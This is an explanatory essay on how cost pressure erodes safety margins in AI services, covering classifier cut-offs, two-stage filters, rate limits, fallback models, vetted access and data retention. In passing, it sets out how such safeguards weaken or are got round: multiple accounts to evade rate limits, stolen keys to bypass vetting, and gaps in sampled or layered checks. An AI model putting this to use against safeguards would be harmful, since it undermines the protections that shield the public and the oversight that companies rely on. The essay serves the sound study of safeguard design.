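# Safety margins in AI deployment settings under cost pressure

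## Why does cutting cost use up a safety margin?

A safety margin is the gap that a system's makers deliberately keep between the performance they expect and the worst performance that they or a regulator will accept. The French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor apparently wrote about factors of safety as early as 1729, and the idea now matters to companies that run AI services such as chatbots and coding assistants. These companies decide how readily a filter blocks suspicious requests, how much traffic to monitor and how many requests to allow each user. Stricter controls cost money and annoy customers, but they let less harm through. A company that keeps loosening its controls to save money until it reaches a limit on failures ends up with no margin. The reason is mostly arithmetic and applies to bridges as well as chatbots.

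### Load, capacity and the safety limit

A steel beam under a warehouse floor might carry an expected load of ten tonnes of stored goods and have a capacity of fifteen tonnes, the most it can withstand. Its safety factor is its capacity divided by its expected load, or 1.5. A beam with a safety factor of exactly 1 can hold the expected load but nothing heavier.

A beam's load and strength are both uncertain. Someone may stack the goods higher than planned, or the steel mill may turn out a weak batch, so even a beam with a safety factor of 1.5 has some chance of failing. The safety limit is the highest failure rate, or level of risk, that the developer or a regulator will accept. Suppose the building authority accepts one collapse a year for every million beams, and the engineer expects one for every five million. The gap between those two rates is the safety margin. The engineer calculates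 the factor from loads in tonnes and the margin from collapse rates, but a larger factor normally gives a larger margin.

The same terms apply, a little more loosely, to a safeguard on an AI system. The load is the effort attackers put into defeating the safeguard, and the capacity is the effort needed to defeat it.

### Deployment settings and classifiers

A deployment setting is something a company can change, without retraining the model, about how it serves a trained model. Examples include a limit on requests per hour and the cut-off of a classifier, which is the running example below.

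A classifier is a smaller AI system that scores each request or answer for danger, and the service blocks anything that scores above a chosen cut-off. Blocking a harmless request, such as a chemistry teacher's question about fertiliser, is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a miss, or false negative. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no cut-off eliminates both errors. Raising the cut-off blocks fewer requests, so false positives fall and misses rise.

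Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones a day. Each false positive costs the company ten cents in lost business and complaints, and its safety limit is a miss rate of 2%.

| Cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Daily cost of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| 60 | 3.0% | 0.9% | $3,000 |
| 70 | 1.8% | 1.4% | $1,800 |
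| 80 | 1.0% | 2.0% | $1,000 |
| 90 | 0.5% | 3.1% | $500 |

### The cheapest permitted setting

A manager who wants the cheapest row within the limit will pick a cut-off of 80, where the miss rate is exactly 2%. The same result holds for any service of the same general shape, so it depends little on the particular figures in the table.

Write t for how loose the setting is, C(t) for what it costs to run the service at that setting, p(t) for the failure rate and p_max for the safety limit. The company's problem is:

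minimise C(t), subject to p(t) ≤ p_max.

Suppose that cost always falls as the setting loosens, and that the failure rate p(t) rises without sudden jumps and eventually passes the limit p_max. If p(t) is below p_max, the company can loosen the setting slightly and stay within the limit, because p has no jumps. Doing so lowers the cost, so no setting below the limit can be the cheapest one permitted. The cheapest permitted setting is therefore the one where p(t) = p_max, and the margin, p_max − p(t), is zero.

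Mathematicians call a constraint active when it holds with equality at the optimum. This is common in engineering design. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) says that the optimal solution is "usually" at the boundary of the permitted region, and describes reliability-based design as a way of moving the solution back from that boundary.

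A company can use up its safety margin without being reckless or deciding to abolish it. The company in this argument always obeys its safety limit. A dozen small adjustments, each within the limit and made for a sensible business reason, would also use up the margin. If the company can adjust only in coarse steps, some margin may remain by accident. For example, if it could choose only 70 or 90, it would stop at 70 and keep an unplanned margin of 0.6 percentage points.

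There are two exceptions, and in both the assumption about cost fails. In one, cost stops falling before the setting reaches the limit. A floor beam strong enough to be safe may still bounce underfoot, so the builder chooses a stiffer one to keep the tenants happy, which also makes the floor stronger than safety requires. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has a similar reason to cap requests, since beyond some number a heavy user costs more in computing than the subscription brings in. If that number lies well inside the safe region, the most profitable cap is also safe.

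The other exception is an objective that already counts the cost of failure. Suppose the company puts a price of $200 on every miss. At a cut-off of 80, false positives cost $1,000 and twenty misses cost $4,000, for a total of $5,000. At 70 the total is $4,600, the lowest in the table, so the company will stay there voluntarily. But the price has to be high enough. At $20 a miss, the cheapest cut-off is 90, which breaks the limit, so the company goes back to 80 and again has no margin. The harm from a miss often falls on people outside the company, and a company that counts only its own losses will tend to arrive at the lower price.

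### What measurement error adds

So far we have assumed that the company knows its failure rate exactly. In practice it has only an estimate from a test, and it adjusts the setting until that estimate, rather than the true rate, equals the limit.

Suppose the test is fair, meaning its errors average out to zero and are as likely to be high as low, and its estimate is 2.0%. The true rate is then about equally likely to be above or below 2%, so a service tuned to sit exactly on its limit is over the limit about half the time. Other knowledge, such as the record of a similar system, can shift those odds.

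A more precise test reduces how far over the limit the service is likely to be, but the odds of being over stay near even. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) shows this in the design of a pair of telecommunication satellites. The study first optimised the satellites as though every quantity were known, then calculated how often the result would miss its requirements once the uncertainties were included. The optimised design only just met two requirements, one on the time needed to raise the orbit and one on propellant. The chances of missing them were 50.45% and 50.30%, even though the two quantities varied very little, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 1.28% and 1.43% of their means. "Failure" in the study means exceeding a requirement, not losing a satellite. The study then tried margins of one, two and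 three standard deviations.

### Choosing among several settings

The even odds apply to a company that tests one setting. Companies usually compare several, which makes the odds worse, because they are more likely to choose a setting that looked safer in testing than it is.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect "the optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper. They imagined a decision-maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Although each estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen alternative is too high on average, because an alternative can rank first by being good or by having a lucky estimate. In their simplest case, three alternatives are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.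 The average is 0.56 with two alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the overestimate of the chosen alternative's value averages zero or more. Call the chosen alternative A and the truly best one B. The overestimate is A's estimate minus A's true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, or A would not have been chosen, and A's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. The overestimate is therefore at least B's estimate minus B's true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

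For failure rates, where lower is better, choosing the configuration with the best test result tends to understate the true rate. Suppose ten configurations of a service all have a true miss rate of 2%, and test results have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 1.54%. A company that counts the 0.46-point difference as safety margin is mistaken, because the chosen configuration's true miss rate is still 2%.

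The curse is weaker when the alternatives really differ, because the truly best one then wins more often. This helps less than the 2006 paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in their simulation and published larger figures. With three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it is 0.07. Neighbouring positions of a single cut-off are likely to differ by much less than that. Shared error also weakens the curse. If every configuration faces the same test prompts, and those prompts happen to be easy, all the estimates come out too low together and choosing between them adds less bias, though the shared error remains.

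A company under cost pressure does not even look for the lowest failure rate. It looks for the cheapest configuration that passes. Suppose five configurations are all truly over the limit, and each has a 30% chance of passing its test by luck. Each fails with probability 0.7, and if the tests are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one passes is

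1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Suppose a company tests five configurations, all unsafe, and deploys the cheapest one that passes. If the test catches each bad configuration 70% of the time, and the results are independent, the company will deploy a bad one 83% of the time. Adding a safe option barely helps if it costs more, because the company would reach it only when all five cheaper ones had failed, which happens at most 17% of the time. The 83% figure also applies to a team that starts with one unsafe configuration and makes a trivial change after each failed test, for up to five attempts. If the five configurations are tested on the same prompts, they tend to pass or fail together, and the figure drops from 83% towards 30%. Statistical corrections for repeated testing exist, but they require a count of all attempts, including abandoned ones.

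### Optimised structures and small imperfections

So far, the design has behaved as calculated and only the measurement has been wrong. Structural engineers found that optimising a structure can also make its real strength fall further below its calculated strength than it would in a less optimised design.

The work concerns buckling, in which a slender column pressed from both ends bows sideways at some critical load and gives way before it is crushed. Calculations for a perfect column or shell give a sharp critical load, but real ones have dents, slightly crooked members and uneven walls. In 1945 the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out the consequences of these imperfections. As *Reliability-based design optimization of shells with uncertain geometry using adaptive Kriging metamodels* (2011) summarises his result, an imperfect structure bends away gradually from the ideal path and fails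 at a smooth peak load rather than a sharp branching point. For some shapes that peak is far below the load calculated for a perfect structure. *Imperfection Sensitivity* (Bushnell, 2011) presents predictions from Koiter's theory for thin cylinders squeezed along their length and spheres under outside pressure, and calls the effect of an initial imperfection on a shell's load-carrying capacity dramatic.

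The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson drew the connection with optimisation in a 1972 paper, *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability*. An optimiser generally removes material wherever a member has strength to spare, because the extra material adds weight and cost. This leaves many slender members close to their critical loads at the same time. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, explain that the different ways of buckling then interact, which amplifies the effect of imperfections and lowers the load the structure can actually bear. In a less economical structure, a stiff neighbour might have held a bending member in place. Triantafyllidis and Peek (1992), in *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids*, report that most structures whose buckling modes nearly coincide are extremely sensitive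 to the shape of small, unavoidable imperfections.

Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, call it "ironic" that attempts to optimise performance produce dangerous structures. They do not claim this always happens. Some optimised structures in their book are safe, and one optimised dome is less sensitive to imperfections than a non-optimal one. The outcome depends on the shape and on what the designer set the optimiser to do.

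Making a structure's strength more consistent can lower its average strength. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) designed a small star-shaped dome twice from the same volume of material. The first design maximised the average buckling load over many random imperfections, and the second also penalised the scatter around that average. The second design had about 49% of the first's scatter and 65% of its average strength, so scatter relative to the average fell by only about a quarter. Because it is weaker on average, the second dome is not the safer choice for every load.

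These lessons from structural engineering apply to an AI service only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a company combines several safeguards, such as a classifier on requests, another on answers, and human review behind both. If the company cuts back each safeguard until the combined system just meets the limit, each one depends on the others working as well as they did in the test, so one unexpected weakness puts the whole service over the limit.

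In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1997) gave a general rule that "the closer you meet specifications the worse the performance will be when overloaded." One of his two examples is a telephone exchange, a subject he knew from working at Bell Telephone Laboratories. If engineers size it for exactly the maximum traffic, service degrades as soon as traffic goes slightly over. The other example is a bridge. According to the slides for his lecture on the subject, *Learning to Learn* (2003), an "optimized" 30-ton bridge will fail at one pound over. This is too neat if taken literally, because real bridges vary in strength and some would fail before 30 tons. But the rule also addresses how bad things get just past the limit, which the failure rate alone leaves out. Hamming's remedy was to design systems so that performance declines gradually. If an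 AI company's reviewers can handle exactly the usual number of alerts, the company has not built in a gradual decline, and alerts will pile up when a new attack spreads.

### When margin is waste

An obvious objection is that a safety margin has drawbacks, and that it is wasteful if nobody has worked out what it is worth. An aircraft built with a safety factor of 5 would probably be too heavy to take off. In the invented service above, tightening the cut-off from 80 to 70 blocks 8,000 more harmless requests a day, some of them from people who really need the answer. The company will find it hard to justify refusing those people if it cannot name the harm that the tighter cut-off prevents.

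The reply is right more often than cautious people admit. Allowances pile up when several teams each add a little without telling the others, and a regulator may already have built room into the safety limit. Running close to the limit is reasonable where the failure rate is well measured, failures are minor and show quickly, and the company can tighten the setting again within a day. The reply is also right where the objective already counts the full cost of failure, including outsiders' losses. The optimum then includes whatever margin is worth having, so adding more is waste.

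A margin set without a calculation can be too small as easily as too large, so the lack of a calculation is not a general argument for cutting it. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) shows both errors arising from one customary allowance. Engineers often design with a "basis value", a deliberately low figure for a material's strength that nearly all samples exceed. The study applied a basis value to a simple bar under tension. When the target was 99% reliability, the designer could have removed material and still met it. When the target was one failure in ten million, the same practice gave a failure chance that was too high by orders of magnitude. A cost-cutter who saw only the first result would have good reason to trim the allowance, but doing so in the second case would weaken a bar that was already too weak.

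## Which settings of an AI service trade cost against safety?

A classifier's cut-off is one of several settings that a company can loosen to save money. The company also chooses how large a classifier to run, how much traffic it checks, how many requests each account may make, what happens to a blocked request and who pays for it, which customers to exempt, and how long to keep records. These settings affect one another. For example, a company can block more requests if it sends the blocked ones to a weaker model.

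### The cut-off

Take a larger service than the one above, with 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Misses a day | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Looser | 95% | 0.1% | 50 | about 10,000 |

Moving from the looser cut-off to the strict one prevents 40 misses a day but blocks about 90,000 more harmless requests, or 2,250 for every miss prevented. At ten cents per false positive, preventing each miss costs $225. The cost is high because harmful requests are rare. About 91% of the requests that the classifier blocks at the looser cut-off are harmless, and about 99% are at the strict one. A company should be willing to pay $225 to keep someone from getting help with a biological weapon, but it might not pay that much to prevent an insulting poem.

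The company in the previous section fixed the failure rate it would accept and then cut its costs. AI developers sometimes limit false alarms first and then reduce failures as far as they can. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built to block requests for help with chemical weapons. The researchers set the cut-offs by capping false positives and then choosing the combination that caught the most attacks. One cap allowed false positives to rise by half a percentage point on a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method limits the annoyance to customers without limiting how many attacks are missed. If attackers improve, the cap on false positives doesn't change, so more attacks get through.

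*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) combines the two error rates in a weighted sum. For detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, it weights the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This is less lax than it looks, because the two rates cover very different numbers of requests. In the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000 requests, while one point of misses is 10. The weighting therefore treats one miss as about as bad as 1,000 false positives. The strict cut-off adds 2,250 false positives for each miss it prevents, so this rule would choose the looser one.

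An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are wrongly refused. A rate of 0.1% can mean that everyone is occasionally inconvenienced or that the product is nearly useless to a few professions. When Kramár and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of a set of harmless cybersecurity questions. Anthropic does not currently recommend its Fable models for professional biology research because the safeguards catch a large fraction of questions that have both harmless and harmful uses (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*). Shortly before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI similarly warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended and sometimes to stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

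### Improving the classifier

Changing the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Suppose the company's retrained classifier stops 99% of harmful requests while blocking only 0.1% of harmless ones. That gives 10 misses and about 10,000 false positives a day, the better figure from each row of the table. The company can keep this result, or it can loosen the new cut-off until misses rise back to 50 and use the whole improvement to reduce complaints. A company minimising cost will loosen the cut-off if its only safety rule is a limit of 50 misses. An announcement that false positives have fallen is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate on the same tests.

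Anthropic's early classifiers improved by refusing less traffic and blocking more attacks. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. A later version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%, and it let fewer attacks through when the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. This comparison somewhat favors the later version, because the testers had aimed their prompts at the prototype.

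Retraining can also reduce one type of error and increase the other. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes training a classifier on many variations of jailbreaks that testers had already reported. The success rate of a later batch of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse that rise by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

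The model's training can also change the trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Classifier size and the share of traffic it reads

Larger classifiers are generally more accurate but cost more to run. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the larger ones caught more attacks. But Kramár and colleagues point out that a classifier as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of the service. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked in a public challenge, and that it had aimed for fewer false positives. The company wrote that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the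 test results implied. A safety margin based on those results should be reduced to account for the difference.

A company can also save money by checking only a sample of requests. This works better against persistent misuse than against a single request. If a company checks a random 10% of requests and the check is always right, it has a 10% chance of catching any single harmful request. If the same person sends 20 harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. By then the service has probably answered most of the others, so sampling is better for reviewing misuse afterwards than for blocking it.

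Two-stage filtering reads everything and still saves most of the money. Suppose a cheap first check costs 1% of the model's running cost and passes the most suspicious 5% of traffic to a second check, which would cost 25% if it read everything. The total is

1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%,

instead of 25%. A false positive at the first stage costs only some computing, because the second check clears most of them before the customer notices anything. The company can therefore afford a strict cut-off at the first stage. If the first stage passed on 10% of traffic instead of 5%, the total would rise only to 3.5%.

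In a two-stage filter, harmful requests that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful requests to the second, and the second catches 99% of those, the pair catches 94%. Improving the second stage can't raise that above 95%. A company that saves computing by sending less traffic to the second stage lowers that maximum, and testing the second stage alone will not reveal the change.

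### What the checks cost in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved chemical-weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of traffic refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper successor, developed in several steps.

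A single classifier that read requests and answers together replaced separate classifiers for each. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more. A smaller classifier, about a third as expensive to run, was then added in front of it to read all traffic and pass on roughly 10%. This cut the total cost sharply, and the first stage now accounted for about 77% of what remained. If running the second stage on all traffic would cost 1 unit, the first stage costs about 0.33 and the second, which reads a tenth of the traffic, costs 0.10.

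So the researchers chose a linear probe as a first stage that needs less computation. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers as it writes, and a linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, trained to give a high score when the conversation is harmful. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no work. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the final system judges a suspicious exchange, it averages the probe's score with the second classifier's.

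| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about an eighth as much as the two-stage version without a probe, and red-teamers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt, but it refuses slightly more traffic. During a month-long trial on real requests, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system flagged only 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

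Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports in its summary that, since January 2025, extra computing has fallen from 23.7% to roughly 1% and refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop. The fall in computing is well supported. The new design accounts for less of the drop in refusals than the summary suggests, because the previous generation in the paper's table had already reached 0.073%, and going from there to 0.050% is a fall of about a third. The 0.38% figure is also rough, since it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 1% figure applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The second-stage classifier would make up a bigger share of the cost of running a cheaper model.

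Google's results support the same conclusion. In the design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends only uncertain ones to a Gemini model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reading under 10% of requests, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash reading every request, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Unlike in Anthropic's design, a high-confidence score from the probe can trigger a block without review by a second model, so some of the probe's false positives will reach customers.

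OpenAI uses a more expensive approach, in which small classifiers pick out sensitive content and a model then reads the written safety policy and reasons about whether the content breaks it. In some launches this reasoning took up to 16% of total computing, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's percentages, because it is a share of the total and theirs are additions to the model's cost. If the other 84% all went on running the model, OpenAI's figure would be an addition of about 19%.

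OpenAI often launches with stricter policies and plenty of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It runs some checks while the model answers or afterwards so that customers don't have to wait, but a user may then see harmful material before the company can intervene. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself wherever outside customers let it use tools, which the company said came at "significant compute cost".

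### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make, which improves safety by limiting how many times an attacker can try. It costs little to run, but a strict limit turns away heavy users, who may be the company's best customers.

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability 0.001, whatever happened on the attempts before. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

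1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. On these assumptions, a company that raises its limit from 100 to 1,000 makes a successful attack more than six times as likely.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has a single account. Someone with ten accounts and 100 attempts on each again has a 63% chance of succeeding. A per-account limit therefore protects only as well as the company can link one person's accounts or make new ones hard to get.

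The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because a method that has failed once will often fail again. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a method that works 1% of the time, and the other nine have nothing that works. The average success rate is still 0.001, but about 6% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts and 10% within 1,000, so raising the limit adds four percentage points of risk instead of more than fifty. If attackers learn from their failures, however, their later attempts are better than their early ones, and a limit that cuts off the later ones reduces risk more than the formula suggests. Success also depends on the target, so a single success rate averages over very different attempts. In the tests that Sharma and colleagues ran, only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 did for the easiest.

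Rate limits also slow the search for a working attack more than they stop someone from using one. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that a person trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Few paying customers would accept a limit low enough to stop someone from getting that many answers in that time.

### Charging for blocked requests

A company can charge for blocked requests as well as limit their number. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company counts blocked requests against a customer's rate limit and bills for some of them. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays if the subject is biology, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity or one of the remaining harms. If the block comes partway through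 an answer, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already sent, whatever the subject.

Anthropic says on its help page that it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, it charges in the three categories where it has measured the fewest false positives, and it may change the list as it takes more measurements. This choice is sensible because every false positive in a billed category makes an honest customer pay for nothing. The classifier for competing AI models, however, enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms rather than protecting public safety.

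The charge probably deters large automated campaigns more than determined individuals, though an attacker using a stolen account would not pay it. If a blocked request costs one cent, 1,000 attempts cost $10, which would stop hardly anyone, but 10 million cost $100,000.

Charging is also unusual among these settings because the strict choice brings in money. A company under cost pressure has a reason to bill for more of the requests it blocks, including those it blocks by mistake. The main deterrent is that this annoys customers.

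### Fallback or refusal

A company can refuse a blocked request or pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. For its Fable models, Anthropic currently sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques to the older Opus 4.8. It refuses attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps unless the user turns it off, but developers who build on the models have to set it up themselves.

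Fallback makes a false positive cheaper because the customer gets a weaker answer instead of none, and this changes which cut-off is worth choosing. In the invented service, the strict cut-off blocks 90,000 more harmless requests a day than the looser one, which costs an extra $9,000. If fallback cuts the cost of each false positive from ten cents to two, the extra cost falls to $1,800, and preventing each miss costs $45 instead of $225.

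The risk is that the weaker model gives harmful help. It has its own safeguards, but a company that uses fallback is also relying on the weaker model being too limited to do serious damage in that subject. The company has to recheck that assumption whenever it changes the fallback model, and it will be under pressure to choose a more capable one because customers want good answers.

The customer also faces smaller drawbacks. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. For developers who use the automatic version, Anthropic keeps sending a conversation to the fallback model for about an hour after a block, to avoid paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. One false positive can therefore lower the quality of a whole afternoon's work. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit,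 the customer still gets the refusal.

### Access for vetted users

A company can set different cut-offs for different groups of users. This can reduce both kinds of error without improving the classifier, because some groups send a larger share of harmful requests than others. Across the whole invented service, the strict cut-off blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Suppose that 10,000 of the daily requests come from accounts with warning signs, and that 100 of those are harmful. If the classifier is as accurate on this group as on everyone else, the strict cut-off stops 99 harmful requests and blocks 99 harmless ones. That makes it worth using for this group, even if it blocks too many harmless requests to use for everyone.

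OpenAI does something like this with Astra, which refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk. OpenAI initially gave full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

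Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved partners. People doing defensive security work can apply for looser safeguards on its Opus models through its Cyber Verification Program. Its 2025 safeguards report described a similar exemption from the classifiers that guard against weapons misuse. Staff manually checked whether each applicant organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

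Vetting takes staff time, and it probably favours established organisations over a lone researcher with an equally good reason to ask. Loosening the vetting is riskier than slightly loosening a cut-off, because an exempt user bypasses the classifier completely. An attacker could pass the vetting or steal the key that an approved customer's software uses to log in. Anthropic judged both unlikely. It monitors exempt customers' usage, sets security requirements for them and pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys.

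Companies can also sell vetted access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Such a company loses revenue when it turns away a legitimate applicant, so it has a commercial reason to approve more applicants.

### Keeping records for later review

Classifiers that judge one request at a time can miss misuse that only becomes apparent over many. Forty related questions about a laboratory technique over three weeks may show what somebody is trying to make, even if any one of them would be unremarkable. To find such patterns, a company normally has to store its customers' requests and the model's answers. Checks on these records can also be slower and more thorough. Anthropic noted in its 2025 safeguards report that they can outperform real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for the answer.

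The main cost of keeping customers' data is lost business. Many companies have legal or contractual duties that make it hard to let a supplier store their data, so they want zero data retention, where the supplier keeps nothing after it has answered. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default for Fable and Mythos models is to keep requests and answers for at least 30 days. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company reversed this policy less than three months after introducing it, following objections from business customers.

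The 30-day retention default remains, but Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable models for a limited time, for their internal applications. It intends to move these customers to a system that keeps the monitoring records on cloud servers they control. Until then, real-time classifiers still scan their traffic, but Anthropic lacks the stored history it would need to spot a pattern that develops slowly or to investigate one afterwards.

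OpenAI kept zero data retention for its most advanced models and is trying to recover the information it loses as a result. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. In August 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing with a few customers. The system looks for signs of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026). If that works, it will improve the trade-off between privacy and detection, just as a better classifier improves the one between misses and false positives. But a warning without the conversation gives OpenAI less evidence for deciding whether the customer is dangerous or the alarm is false.

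## Does commercial pressure push these settings toward the limit?

A company that only minimised cost would loosen its settings until it reached its safety limit. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputations, so cost calculations alone can't show what they do. The evidence on AI services is patchy, and much of it concerns decisions that are similar to changing a setting but not quite the same.

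### The incentive to drop a classifier

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company's bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models, which reduces profits. Some rivals use similar classifiers and others don't, and he wrote that nothing required companies to keep them. He feared this could become a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies remove their classifiers to save money.

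In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two companies could each save $3 million a year by dropping their classifiers, but each company that did so would cost itself and the other an expected $2 million a year, because an attack planned with either company's model would damage trust in the whole industry. The table shows one company's yearly gain or loss.

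| | Rival keeps its classifier | Rival drops its classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its classifier | $0 | −$2 million |
| Company drops its classifier | +$1 million | −$1 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $1 million better off without its classifier. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their classifiers and each loses $1 million a year.

This result depends on who suffers the damage. If dropping the classifier cost the company $4 million instead of $2 million, it would keep the classifier whatever its rival did. If nearly all the harm fell on the public, both companies would profit from dropping their classifiers and would have no selfish reason to agree to keep them. Amodei also calls the problem a negative externality, meaning harm to outsiders, which fits this last case better than "prisoner's dilemma" does. He thinks voluntary standards and outside evaluations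 may help, but that the problem may ultimately need government action, starting with transparency rules.

A company also has less reason to drop its classifier when doing so saves less. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. If the saving in the example shrank in proportion, from $3 million to $0.6 million, a company would lose money by dropping its classifier. Amodei says Anthropic will keep working on efficiency and suggests that companies share such advances. But cheaper classifiers do little to reduce the pressure to loosen the cut-off, because the main benefit of loosening it is fewer annoyed customers.

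Amodei has a stake in this. Anthropic already pays for classifiers, so a rule requiring them everywhere would cost it little and would remove a price advantage from rivals that don't use them. He is also well placed to know what classifiers cost, and the 5% figure is plausible. But his warning is a prediction, and he doesn't name any company that has removed a classifier.

### Drifting toward a boundary nobody can see

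The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described a more gradual process. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work stops being safe. Managers press for cheaper work, and staff find easier ways of doing their jobs. People constantly try small variations and tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Rasmussen expected this to produce a "systematic migration" toward the safety boundary, and possibly an accident if the organisation crosses it and can't go back.

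The earlier argument assumes that a cost-minimising company knows its limit and stops there, but in Rasmussen's account an organisation often can't see the limit and so may go past it. Several layers of protection can make the limit harder to see, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, independently of each other, so together they miss 0.25%. If one team loosens its filter until it misses 20%, the pair misses 1%, four times as many. That team may well see no incident, and the people running the other filter may loosen theirs too, believing the first still works as before.

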